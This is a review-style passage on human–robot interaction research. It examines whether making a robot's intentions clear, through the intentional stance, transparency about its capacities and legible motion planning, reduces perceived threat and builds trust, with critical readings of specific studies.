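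One problem with Ferrari and colleagues' measures is that the scale for humanlike appearance includes the statement that the robot looks "too much like a human". Anyone who agrees with that is already objecting to the robot, so its scores for appearance and damage will tend to rise together. The other problem is that the four statements about damage mix identity threat with fear of misuse and loss of control. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the individual statements followed a similar pattern.

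*I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in three studies with 55, 60 and 67 participants, most of them female students aged about nineteen. Each participant rated photographs of twelve robots, four of each type. In all three studies, the blurring of the line between people and machines accounted for the differences in perceived damage. The robots' appearance accounted for the blurring, except in the comparison of mechanical robots with humanoids in the third study, which used new photographs. The pattern may not be specific to Europe, since Ferrari and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which androids also seemed more threatening than humanoids.

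The finding is therefore fairly consistent for photographs of androids, but people may feel differently when they meet one. Ferrari and colleagues mention an observation of 24 people interacting with a Geminoid, in which 45 of 70 comments included some positive feeling. Androids are also an unusual kind of robot. Nobody would mistake Pepper, PARO or a medicine trolley for a person, so a hospital that uses them has little reason to expect this reaction.

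### Seeing a mind in a robot

A robot might also threaten human distinctiveness by seeming to have a mind. Researchers who study mind attribution usually separate agency (capacities such as planning and self-control) from experience (feelings such as pain and joy). People attribute both to robots to some degree because of how they make sense of behaviour in general.

In Ferrari and colleagues' first study, people attributed more experience to androids than to other robots, but this did not explain why they expected androids to do more damage. Müller and colleagues examined the question in more detail in their second and third studies and got inconsistent results. They compared the three types of robot in pairs and tested whether differences in agency or experience could explain why one type blurred the human–machine boundary more than another. In the second study, agency helped explain one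 of the three comparisons and experience explained none. In the third, agency helped explain two and experience one.

People who saw more of a mind in a robot also tended to expect it to do more damage. The correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.13 to 0.49, but which ones were clear varied between studies. In the second study, perceived agency was clearly correlated with perceived damage for mechanical robots and humanoids but not for androids. In the third, the correlation was clear for humanoids and androids but not for mechanical robots.

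These studies were not a strong test of whether robots seem more threatening when they appear to have minds. The robots in the photographs differed in appearance, and participants had to guess at any mental abilities from that. Müller and colleagues point out that people may have found it hard to imagine that a robot in a photograph could feel or plan anything.

A better test would keep the robot's appearance constant and change what people believe about the mind behind it. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Stein and Ohler that came close, using digital characters instead of robots. Participants watched two characters have an emotional exchange and found it eeriest when they believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences. The result suggests that beliefs about a mind can be unsettling even when appearance stays the same, although eeriness is not the same as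 perceived threat.

### Robots that can disregard commands

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed participants in the United States one of two versions of a video of robots doing various tasks. One version presented the robots as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and the other as able only to follow commands. People who saw the autonomous version rated robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater identity threat. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain these attitudes, and realistic threat was often the more important.

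*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* observes that some researchers use "autonomy" to mean a lack of user control and others use it to mean a sophisticated mental faculty. People who hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot may dislike losing control over it, or they may find its intelligence threatening.

The video also combined acting independently with being able to disobey. The ward robot could choose its own route and still stop whenever a nurse told it to, which would make it autonomous in only the first sense. Złotowski and colleagues did not include a robot like that, so their participants may have been reacting mostly to the ability to disobey.

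Autonomy may also leave people with mixed feelings. *Robocalypse?* reports an experiment in which 163 German university students read about a robot called VIVA that had either high or low autonomy. Students felt more torn about the highly autonomous version, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after further controls, and they did not list more conflicting thoughts and feelings about it. Feeling torn is different from feeling threatened, and someone may feel torn because they see the advantages of a robot that needs no supervision.

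### Triage, refusing entry and other functions

A robot's function can affect how threatening it seems, as can its appearance and independence. For *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, Aymerich-Franch and Gómez (2024) surveyed 1,092 people in 20 countries about 26 functions that social robots already perform in healthcare. Participants rated how much each function threatened human autonomy, privacy, safety, fairness, societal well-being and accountability, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

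The two functions rated most threatening were triage and refusing entry to a building. In triage, a robot measures patients' vital signs and then offers a preliminary diagnosis or decides who needs attention most urgently. A robot might refuse entry to someone with a fever or without a compulsory face mask, for example. Both functions had a median rating of 3 for their threat to autonomy, safety and accountability. Triage also had a median of 3 for its threat to privacy, and refusing entry had the same median for its threat to fairness.

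The median threat rating was no higher than 3, or medium, for any function on any of the six principles. However, almost half of the participants could have rated a function 4 or 5 without raising its median above 3. Privacy was the most common concern, with a median of 3 for eight functions, including patient registration and patrolling. The median for societal well-being was below 3 for every function.

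Participants also rated, from 1 to 4, whether policymakers should promote robots in different roles. A robot that assists a nurse scored 3.36, while one that does a nurse's work by itself scored 2.22. For doctors, the scores were 3.11 and 1.78. Even for receptionists, where a mistake would usually matter less, people preferred an assistant (3.51) to a replacement (2.79). These ratings measure acceptance rather than threat, but they fit the same pattern. People were generally willing to promote robots for functions such as delivery, which is the ward robot's job.

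Aymerich-Franch and Gómez suggest that people may be uneasy about giving robots authority over them. This is plausible, since a robot that ranks patients or guards a door makes decisions that people have to accept. But people may also be uneasy because triage involves sensitive medical data, because mistakes in it could be fatal, or because a robot working alone as a nurse could take a nurse's job. The ratings don't show how much each of these worries contributed.

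The researchers recruited the participants online, and the sample was young, with an average age of 28. About two-thirds had never interacted with a social robot. Their general fear of robots was fairly low, averaging 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were split on whether robots steal people's jobs, with 38 per cent somewhat agreeing and 42 per cent somewhat disagreeing. Older patients might answer differently, especially those who would have to wait in a queue run by a robot.

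### Which threats a clear intention could remove

Understanding a robot's intentions is most likely to reduce the fear of a collision. If a patient in a corridor stiffens because she can't tell whether a robot will turn, knowing that it will pass on her left gives her the information she lacks. This knowledge should also reduce the part of robot anxiety that comes from not knowing what a robot will do. It would not help her to learn that the robot was about to squeeze between her and her drip stand, because her fear would then be justified.

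Fear of a robot that can disregard commands is harder to remove by explaining its intentions, because the fear concerns what the robot could do later. Someone may believe that a robot's goal is to deliver medicines and still worry that nobody could stop it if its software failed. A working stop button would address that worry more directly than explaining the robot's goal.

People usually already know a triage robot's intention, which is to rank patients by urgency, and some of them object to that. They may want to know how it reaches its decisions, who is responsible for mistakes and whether a nurse can overrule it. An honest statement of intent could even make a patient feel more threatened, if she learned that the manufacturer was going to sell her data.

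The porter's job depends on the hospital's plans, so his fear of losing it isn't a mistake about what the robot will do next either. The hospital could reassure him by guaranteeing his job, but if it intends to cut jobs, being more open about its plans would confirm his fear.

Understanding a robot's intentions is least likely to reduce identity threat. An android that announces every movement still looks like a person, and someone who thinks such machines devalue human life has not misunderstood its intentions. Making it obvious that the android is a machine might help more. Ferrari and colleagues consider giving androids a distinctive mark, such as a tattoo or special clothing, but doubt this would be enough, because the mixture of human and mechanical features may itself be disturbing.

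Intergroup research offers one reason to think a robot's purpose could matter even for these broader threats. Müller and colleagues note that emphasising a shared goal can reduce conflict between human groups. They suggest that people might accept a robot more readily if they could see that they needed it to achieve something they wanted, but they did not test this. For example, a porter who wants fewer night shifts might welcome a robot that takes them over, as long as he believes the hospital will still employ him during the day.

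## How people attribute intentions to robots

People usually explain each other's behaviour by inferring what the other person knows and wants. A patient explains a robot in the same way when she sees it slow down near a doorway and thinks it has noticed a nurse coming out and wants to let her through. The patient sees only the change in speed and infers the rest. Clear intentions can make robots less threatening only if people explain robots' behaviour in this way and their explanations are roughly right.

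### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, people use the laws of nature and the machine's physical condition, for example to predict that an unplugged computer will not respond. From the design stance, they assume that it will do what its makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, they assume that it has certain information and goals, and they predict its move by working out the best one.

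People can predict a ward robot's behaviour in three ways. A technician who sees that the battery is nearly flat predicts that the robot will soon stop. A nurse predicts that it will halt when she presses the red button, because the button is designed to stop it. A patient assumes that the robot wants to reach bed four and can see her drip stand in the way, so she predicts that it will steer around the stand.

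Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the patient's kind of reasoning into steps. She first decides to treat the robot as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it is for, and what it ought to want. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. She doesn't need to know about its motors or software, so the method suits people meeting a robot for the first time.

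People can take the intentional stance toward a robot, explaining what it does in terms of beliefs and desires, without believing that it has a mind. Dennett pointed out that a chess player who talks about the computer's "information store" will predict the same moves as one who talks about its beliefs. People adopt the stance because it is useful, and they can drop it whenever another stance works better. A nurse can say that a robot "wants" to get past her and, a minute later, report a faulty wheel. Mind attribution goes further because it involves judging that the robot has a mind.

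Dennett later made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. Someone can reject that theory of belief and still accept his account of how people predict and explain behaviour. Experiments with robots test only this account.

### Testing for the intentional stance

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) tested for this stance with 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Each story had three photographs of iCub doing something such as grasping an object or looking at a person. Below them, a slider ran from a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, to a mental one, such as curiosity or a desire. Scores ranged from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

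The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, averaged 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. But the averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so the same robot seemed like a mechanism in some situations and an agent in others. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 had an average on the mechanical side and 27 on the mental side. They tended to push the slider towards one end or the other, so some choices were fairly firm even though the overall average was near the middle.

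iCub was with one other person in eight of the nine stories that averaged above 50. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the presence of people made no difference, but their analysis tested whether answers to those stories were correlated, not whether the scores were higher. The stories differed in many other ways, so the other person's presence may not be the reason for the higher scores.

The test has some weaknesses. Participants could only choose between explanations that the researchers had written, and some of the mechanical ones were not obviously mechanical. When 14 philosophy graduates rated an early version of the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), the mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, and the researchers rewrote 15 pairs. A high score also can't show whether someone believes that iCub has desires or just finds it convenient to talk as if it does.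 The study did not measure trust or threat.

The study by Marchesi and colleagues lacked a human comparison. They tried to create one, but participants found it strange to explain a person's behaviour in mechanical terms. Other researchers have compared humans and robots, with mixed results. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which areas involved in thinking about other minds became active only with human partners. In an earlier study that Marchesi and colleagues discuss, people rated the behaviour of a human and a robot as similarly intentional, but they were less confident about the robot.

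In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) revised the picture test so that researchers could use it to compare individuals, and checked the new version in two studies. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* examined whether people are more likely to adopt the intentional stance when a robot behaves like a human than when it behaves mechanically. The researchers also recorded pupil dilation, a sign of mental effort, which predicted how sensitive individuals were to hints of human-likeness.

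### Why unpredictable machines seem to have minds

One hypothesis is that people see minds in machines partly to make unpredictable behaviour feel manageable. Psychologists call the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings "effectance motivation". When people can't otherwise explain a machine's behaviour, supposing that the machine wants something lets them see a pattern in a series of odd events.

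Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this hypothesis with computers, gadgets and robots in *Making sense by making sentient*. Waytz (2013) describes the experiments in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. In the first study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more of a mind to them. This is a correlation, and people who think of their computer as having moods may remember more of its faults.

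In each of three further studies, people attributed more mental states to unpredictable machines than to predictable ones. Unpredictable machines also produced more activity in brain regions that people use to think about minds.

Another experiment changed people's motivation instead of the robot's behaviour. Everyone watched videos of a robot, but the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group rated the robot as more humanlike than the others did. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because wanting to predict the robot was enough to make it seem more like a person.

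Waytz also describes a 2011 experiment by Friederike Eyssel, Dieta Kuchenbrandt and Simon Bobinger, in which people expected to interact with a robot. Those who expected it to be unpredictable saw it as more humanlike and were more accepting of it than those who expected it to be predictable, so unpredictability does not always put people off. However, they had not yet met the robot, and may not have felt safe when it moved near them.

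Surprising behaviour may also affect how people interpret movement. In *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*, Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch showed 108 people videos of a robotic arm inside a flexible tube, which looked like a plain, faceless pillar. The robot moved either in straight lines at a steady speed or along curved paths at changing speeds, and it responded either as people would expect or surprisingly. For example, viewers who saw three blue bricks and a yellow one would expect the robot to notice the yellow one.

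The curved, changing movement made people more likely to choose explanations based on desires, but only when the robot's behaviour was surprising. Bossema and colleagues cite earlier work by Terada that may explain this. Terada argued that people don't need to attribute intentions to a machine when its design explains what it does. They may do so when it behaves unexpectedly and they can't find a mechanical cause.

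In a study by Bossema and colleagues, participants who were unfamiliar with robots liked the robot less than others did, particularly if they had adopted the intentional stance, meaning they saw the robot as having intentions. The researchers did not assign people to be familiar with robots or to adopt the stance, so the reason for this difference is unclear. Liking is also different from both trust and perceived threat.

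If confusion leads people to see minds in machines, a high score for mind attribution may mean that they find a robot hard to follow rather than that they understand its intentions. People may also see little sign of a mind in a robot that is very easy to follow. Hardly anyone attributes intentions to a lift, because they can see what it is doing from the buttons and floor numbers. A ward robot that ran along a painted line might reassure patients in the same way, because they could predict its movements from its design alone (the design stance).

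### How understanding could reduce threat

The idea that understanding a robot's intentions makes it less threatening depends on a chain of steps. In the hospital corridor, it would go like this:

1. The patient sees the robot turn slightly to her left.
2. She infers that its goal is to get past her and reach bed four.
3. She predicts that it will keep to the left and not stop in front of her.
4. She becomes less uncertain about what is going to happen.
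5. She feels less threatened and stays where she is.

None of these experiments on attributing intentions tested the whole chain. The closest is another study by Waytz and colleagues, which tested whether thinking about something in human terms makes it feel more predictable. People watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. The researchers told them to write about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. People felt better able to understand and predict the two they had written about in human terms.

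This supports a link between attributing intentions and feeling less uncertain. But the researchers measured how well people thought they could predict behaviour, not how well they actually could. Waytz notes that the feeling of mastery may be an illusion. A patient could feel sure she knew where the robot was going and calmly step into its path. The experiment also did not measure threat, so it provides no evidence that feeling less uncertain makes people feel less threatened.

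The second step can fail because people may infer the wrong goal. Dennett called predictions from the intentional stance "very precarious", since they depend on assumptions about what the machine knows, what it is trying to achieve and how well its makers designed it. The patient may assume that the robot has detected her when its sensors have missed her. If it turns its head, she may think it is coming to talk to her when it is only scanning the corridor.

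People can keep explaining a robot's behavior by its intentions even after their predictions about it fail. Dennett observed that when people's predictions about each other fail, they first revise their ideas about what the other person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. If the patient treats the robot the same way, she may decide after it brushes against her that it didn't see her or was in a hurry. The real cause might be a worn wheel, which she could discover only by dropping the intentional stance.

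People may also infer a hostile goal. Waytz describes experiments by Carey Morewedge in which people played games for money against an unknown partner. They were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost money or received an unfair share. If people react to robots in the same way, they will be especially quick to see intentions when something goes wrong. If a robot blocks a patient's way twice, she may decide that it is doing so on purpose. She can predict its next move with more confidence, but she feels more threatened.

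Some of the research on threat suggests that even if the patient correctly infers that the robot's goal is harmless, the sense that it is planning may disturb her. She would have less to fear from its next movement but more reason to wonder what else it could decide to do. A robot that shows where it is going may therefore be more reassuring than one that also seems to have its own reasons for going there.

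### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

If seeing a mind in a robot can be unsettling, it might help to tell people that the robot doesn't have one. The main experiments on this involve children and measured trust and closeness. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) studied 144 Dutch schoolchildren aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced while a hidden operator controlled it.

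An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She explained to half the children that Nao lacked human capacities such as intelligence, self-consciousness and emotions. After the story, for instance, she said that someone had put the story into Nao's computer beforehand. She told the other children unrelated facts, such as that fairy tales often have dragons in them. The two sets of remarks were almost the same length, and Nao did and said the same things in both groups.

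The explanations made the robot seem much less alive to the children. On scales from 1 to 5, children who heard them gave it an average rating of 1.79 for how alive it seemed, compared with 2.95 among the others. Trust was also lower, at 3.89 compared with 4.33. The trust questions were about honesty and benevolence, so they measured something close to moral trust. Closeness hardly differed, at 3.75 compared with 3.89.

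The explanations also made the children's trust more varied, with a standard deviation of 0.94 compared with 0.53. Some children may have concluded that a robot without thoughts can't be honest, while others may have thought its lack of thoughts didn't matter. Average trust was still well above the middle of the scale. The drop isn't necessarily a bad result, since Sweeney's argument implies that a robot's friendly manner is poor evidence of good intentions.

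Earlier studies found that showing children how a robot worked made little or no difference to how they saw it. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that this is because children can believe that people built and control a robot and still believe it has a mind. Learning about a robot's motors and programming therefore may not change what children believe about its feelings.

The researchers had the experimenter give the explanations because a robot that describes its own lack of self-consciousness might seem self-conscious. In a later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot gave the explanations itself. Among 276 children aged eight to ten, those whose robot told them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities trusted it less and felt less close to it. These children also saw the robot as less humanlike, which statistically accounted for part of the differences.

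In the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots* (2021), Caroline van Straten says that children may see robots as potential friends even when they know about their technical limitations. The 2020 experiment fits this, because children who heard the explanations trusted Nao less but felt about as close to it. The researchers did not measure fear or threat, so the experiment does not show whether the explanations made Nao less threatening, though they could have reassured a child who was nervous about what Nao might be thinking.

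### Autonomous or remotely controlled

Telling people who controls a robot has had less effect on trust. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged seven to ten interacted with a Nao robot while an operator controlled it either openly or secretly. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike, but they did not trust it less or feel less close to it. They may have trusted the adult operating it, though the experiment did not test this.

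Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, studied 33 adults in 2025. Participants imagined that they were checking on a friend's home, where the robot Pepper would help them feed the cat. The researchers told 16 participants that Pepper was acting independently and 17 that a person was controlling it, although an operator controlled it in both cases.

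People who believed that Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere than people who thought a person was controlling it, with averages of 6.36 and 5.16 on a scale up to 7. The two groups did not clearly differ in how reliable, capable and ethical they rated it, or in how they behaved. When Pepper asked to see identification, 13 of the 16 people who believed it was autonomous complied, as did 12 of the 17 who thought a person was in control.

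The researchers made seven comparisons of questionnaire scores, so a single difference of this size could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because "sincere" is a confusing word for a robot that someone else is speaking through. The groups also had different experiences. Only the remote-control group saw the control room, and the operator came in before each task to adjust the robot. This could have made the robot seem less sincere, whatever people believed about its autonomy.

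This experiment did measure something close to perceived safety. Discomfort averaged 1.90 in the group that thought Pepper was autonomous and 2.35 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The more threatening robots in Złotowski and colleagues' video could disregard commands, whereas Pepper only made requests that people could refuse. Fallahi and colleagues had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

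Participants' prior attitudes toward robots were more closely related to discomfort. Those who had been more worried about the social influence of robots felt more discomfort with Pepper (a correlation of 0.50), as did those who had been more anxious about interacting with robots (0.46). These attitudes were not clearly correlated with any of the four trust ratings. General unease about robots may therefore affect how comfortable people feel with one without much affecting whether they trust it.

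### Tools and teammates

People can also think of a robot as either an advanced tool or a teammate. Someone who sees it as a tool mainly asks whether it works, which is a matter of performance trust. Someone who sees it as a teammate also expects it to notice what others are doing and support them, so moral trust matters more. This contrast resembles the one between the design stance and the intentional stance but isn't the same, since a chess player may predict a computer's moves from its goals without thinking of it as a partner.

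What people learn about how a robot makes decisions may affect which view they take. In one simulation, 118 people worked with a robot that looked for danger in city scenes. Half learned that it relied on physical evidence, such as sensor readings of weapons, and half that it relied on psychological cues, such as facial expressions. Both groups trusted its judgements more when these matched the signs of danger in the scene. But several measures of people's general attitudes predicted trust better when the robot relied on psychological cues. The researchers attribute this to differences in how readily people accept a robot as a teammate.

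Calling a robot a teammate can change what people think it intends. A nurse who sees the ward robot as a self-steering trolley will move out of its way even when her hands are full. If the hospital has introduced it as a colleague, she may expect it to see that she is busy and wait, and think it rude if it doesn't.

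## Movement that shows what the robot is about to do

A nurse who meets a robot in a hospital corridor has to judge from its movement whether it will wait for her. Experiments show that engineers can plan a robot's movements so that people work out its goal sooner. The evidence that people also feel safer is much weaker, and few of the experiments measured trust.

### Functional, predictable and legible motion

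Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, define three kinds of robot motion:

- Functional motion reaches the goal and avoids collisions.
- Predictable motion is functional motion that matches what people would expect if they already knew the goal.
- Legible motion is functional motion that lets people who don't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

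A robot arm has many joints, so a planner can't check every position the arm could take. A common functional planner tries random positions and links those the arm can move between without a collision, until it has a path to the goal. The arm gets there, but it may twist on the way and seem to be reaching for the wrong object until the last moment.

A predictable planner relies on the assumption that people see the robot as a rational agent and expect it not to waste effort. It scores every possible movement by the effort involved and selects the one with the lowest score. For reaching across a table, Dragan and colleagues calculate the score from the square of the arm's speed, summed over the whole movement, which favours short and smooth paths. But if two objects are close together, the lowest-scoring paths to them start out much alike, so an observer can't tell which object the robot is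 reaching for until late in the movement.

### How an observer infers the goal

To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of what an observer will conclude from each part of its path. Dragan and colleagues use this one:

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The symbols mean the following:

- G is a possible goal, such as one of the cups on a table.
- P(G | path) is the probability that the observer gives to that goal after watching the movement so far.
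- P(G) is the probability the observer gave to it before the robot moved.
- S is the point where the robot's hand started, and Q is where it is now.
- C(path so far) is the cost of the movement from S to Q.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start.
- exp is the exponential function. Each extra unit of cost divides a goal's score by about 2.7.
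- ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each goal's score by the total for all the goals turns the scores into probabilities.

The three terms together measure how much effort the robot has wasted if its goal is G: the effort spent so far, plus the least effort needed to reach G from here, minus the least effort needed to reach G from the start. The observer favours goals for which the robot would have wasted little effort, which puts Dennett's intentional stance into mathematical form.

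Suppose the cost of a path is its length. The robot's hand starts at (0,0), with one cup to the right at (1,4) and another to the left at (−1,4). Each cup is 4.12 units away, and the observer initially thinks both are equally likely targets. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. The table compares two ways of moving the first 2 units.

| First 2 units of the path | Wasted length if the goal is the right cup | Wasted length if the goal is the left cup | Scores (right, left) | Belief in the right cup |
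|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right cup | 0 | 0.42 | 1.00, 0.66 | 60% |
| Out to the right, to (1.2, 1.6) | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.75, 0.32 | 70% |

If the robot moves straight towards the right cup, the observer is only about 60 per cent sure that it is reaching for that cup, because the same movement would be almost as efficient for reaching the left one. If it swings out to the right, the observer is about 70 per cent sure, because that movement is slightly inefficient for reaching the right cup but very inefficient for reaching the left one. The swing makes the whole path only about 7 per cent longer.

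Exaggerating further gains little. If the hand moved directly sideways to (2,0), the observer would be about 71 per cent sure, but the path would be almost 50 per cent longer than the straight one.

The legible planner chooses the path that maximises the probability an observer gives to the robot's true goal, averaged over the movement. The average gives more weight to the early part, because any path makes the goal obvious by the end. If G_R is the true goal, the planner maximises ∫ P(G_R | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) is the weight at time t.

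The model assumes that the observer knows the possible goals and agrees with the planner about which movements are efficient, so a patient who has never heard of bed four can't guess that the robot is going there. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that exaggerated motion can make a robot more legible but less predictable, and that a close, rapid approach may startle people even if they know its purpose.

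### The tea-order experiment

Dragan and colleagues tested all three kinds of motion with 18 people, who each filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Participants could start as soon as they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each participant filled four orders with each kind of motion. The researchers told them only that they were testing three "programs", to avoid drawing attention to the movement. The third order was the main test because the possible cups were close together and further from the robot. Every movement took the same time, so the robot did not reach faster in one version than in another.

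| Motion | Time to infer the goal | Trust | Safety and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Longest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Predictable | Shorter than functional | Higher than functional | Higher than functional |
| Legible | 33% shorter than predictable | Not clearly different from predictable | Same as predictable |

On the third order, 17 of the 18 participants inferred the robot's goal sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well. Legible motion didn't clearly shorten the overall task, partly because some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check.

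*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, reports that legible motion cut the time needed to infer the goal by 33 per cent but did not improve perceived safety. This is correct for the comparison with predictable motion on the ambiguous order. But people felt safer and trusted the robot more with legible motion than with functional motion, which was erratic.

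The researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one, to highlight the harm such paths can do. The chosen paths were also inefficient and put the arm in unnatural positions, so people may have disliked how the arm moved, in addition to not knowing where it was going.

Some participants thought the functional motion was deceptive. One said that the robot "tricked me", and another that it seemed to have its own agenda. Others thought it was searching or picking a cup at random. The planner wasn't designed to deceive anyone, but people tend to see minds in machines they can't predict, and some participants saw a mind that was trying to trick them. But one participant preferred the functional motion to the other two kinds, and a couple thought it was the most intelligent.

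A few people leaned away from the arm during functional motion or walked around it to reach the tray. But they mainly complained that the robot was hard to work with, not that it was dangerous. The researchers suspect that being in a laboratory made people trust the robot too much.

The task may also explain why people felt no safer with legible motion than with predictable motion. A participant who guessed the wrong cup lost a few seconds but was in no more danger. In a corridor, someone who misjudges where a robot is going may step into its path, so clearer movement could matter more to how safe they feel.

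The questionnaires measured trust and safety rather loosely. One trust item was about whether the robot did the right thing at the right time, which partly measures coordination. The four safety and comfort items covered whether the robot would hit the participant, but also whether it liked them.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, and their ratings of predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91. In an online follow-up, 16 people who had no task to coordinate watched videos of both motions and chose the predictable one as the better match for their expectations about 70 per cent of the time. The participants filling tea orders had apparently rated the legible motion as more predictable because it helped them.

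Dragan and colleagues recommend legible motion for tasks that need coordination. They suggest predictable motion when people work close to a robot but do not need to infer its goal, because surprising movements could make them uncomfortable.

### The claim that legible robots seem safer

Researchers who expect legible movement to make people feel safer still cite *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety in a Virtual Human-Robot Path-Crossing Task* (Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch, 2012). *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) notes that this experiment found a correlation between legibility and perceived safety. The correlation doesn't show that legible movement made people feel safer, since people who already felt at ease may have found the robot's movement easier to understand.

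Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues studied how people read each other's movements, without a robot. In pairs, 44 participants picked up numbered objects from a crowded table, relying on body language to avoid each other. People who found their partner's movements more legible also felt safer (a correlation of 0.47) and trusted their partner more (0.58). Participants answered all these questions at the same time, so a pleasant partner could have raised every rating. People may also expect more goodwill from another person than from a robot arm.

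The participants' comments suggest that timing and speed, as well as a clear path, help make a movement easy to follow. Timing came up most often, mentioned by 72 per cent, and many pairs settled into a routine in which one person reached first and the other waited. Speed came up in 45 per cent of cases. One participant found a medium speed easiest to follow, because it was unclear where a slow reach was going and a fast one ended too soon. In the team's earlier work with a robot, the sharp turns of a planner designed for legibility had confused people.

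Knowing a robot's destination is also different from knowing its route. The patient may be sure the robot is going to bed four but not know on which side it will pass her. *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability* treats these as separate parts of legibility and examines which matters more for safety and comfort when a person and a robot cross paths.

### Expressive robot arms

People can find a robot's intentions clear without feeling comfortable near it. In *ExpressMM*, Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two AI models to control a small wheeled robot with an arm. One model chose actions such as approaching, waiting or handing something over, and the other turned them into movements. Twenty-three engineering students watched the robot follow a researcher, hold a tool and help with a simple assembly task. It also nodded, spoke and showed confusion when a request was unclear.

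The students rated how easily they could interpret the robot's intentions at a median of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was only 3, or neutral, for whether they would feel comfortable working near it and for whether it appeared safe. Their trust was lower still, as they tended to agree that they would not trust the robot to hold objects safely (median 4).

Pashangpour and colleagues report in their abstract that participants found the robot predictable and safe, but the ratings were less favourable. The students gave another median rating of 4 to the statement that the robot did not behave predictably. The researchers interpret this as meaning the robot was predictable, but they interpret the same score on the equally negative statement about holding objects as a lack of trust. They also didn't compare the robot with a less expressive one, so the study can't show whether the expressive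 movements affected trust or perceived safety.

Some recent studies of legible motion were not designed to separate trust from threat. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people shared control of a robot arm as it reached for one of two neighbouring objects, and said how intuitive the robot was and how well they had collaborated with it. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), participants watched ten short videos of a robot moving among people. They predicted what it would do next, said how confident they were, and rated how much they would trust it to move safely around people. Because the last question combines trust and safety, the answers can't show whether either changed without the other.

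### Showing which side the robot will pass on

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, argue that people in a corridor care less about where a robot is going than about how it will get past them. A robot heading for the far end makes its destination as clear as possible by going straight, because no efficient path to one end leads towards the other. But a person coming the other way still has to guess whether the robot will pass on the left or the right.

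In their first study, 45 people walked up and down a corridor, putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot came towards them. The researchers compared movements that showed the robot's destination with movements that showed which side it would pass on. People walked more smoothly when the robot showed its passing side, especially when it kept updating its choice during the encounter. They also rated the robot as more competent and found the encounter less mentally and physically demanding. Competence is part of performance trust, but smoother walking and lower effort don't show that people felt less threatened.

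The second study, with another 45 people, tested whether this still works when people are distracted. The researchers' model of the observer divides the costs by a number for inattention, λ. As λ rises, the observer notices less difference between a good path and a poor one, until every goal seems equally likely. In the cup example, raising λ from 1 to 2 would reduce the observer's belief in the right cup from 60 to 55 per cent for the straight path, and from 70 to 60 per cent for the wider one.

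Legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve. They may have benefited from its clear movements without noticing them. If so, questionnaires will underestimate how useful legible motion is, but such motion also can't do much to reassure people who haven't noticed it.

### Legibility compared with speed and manners

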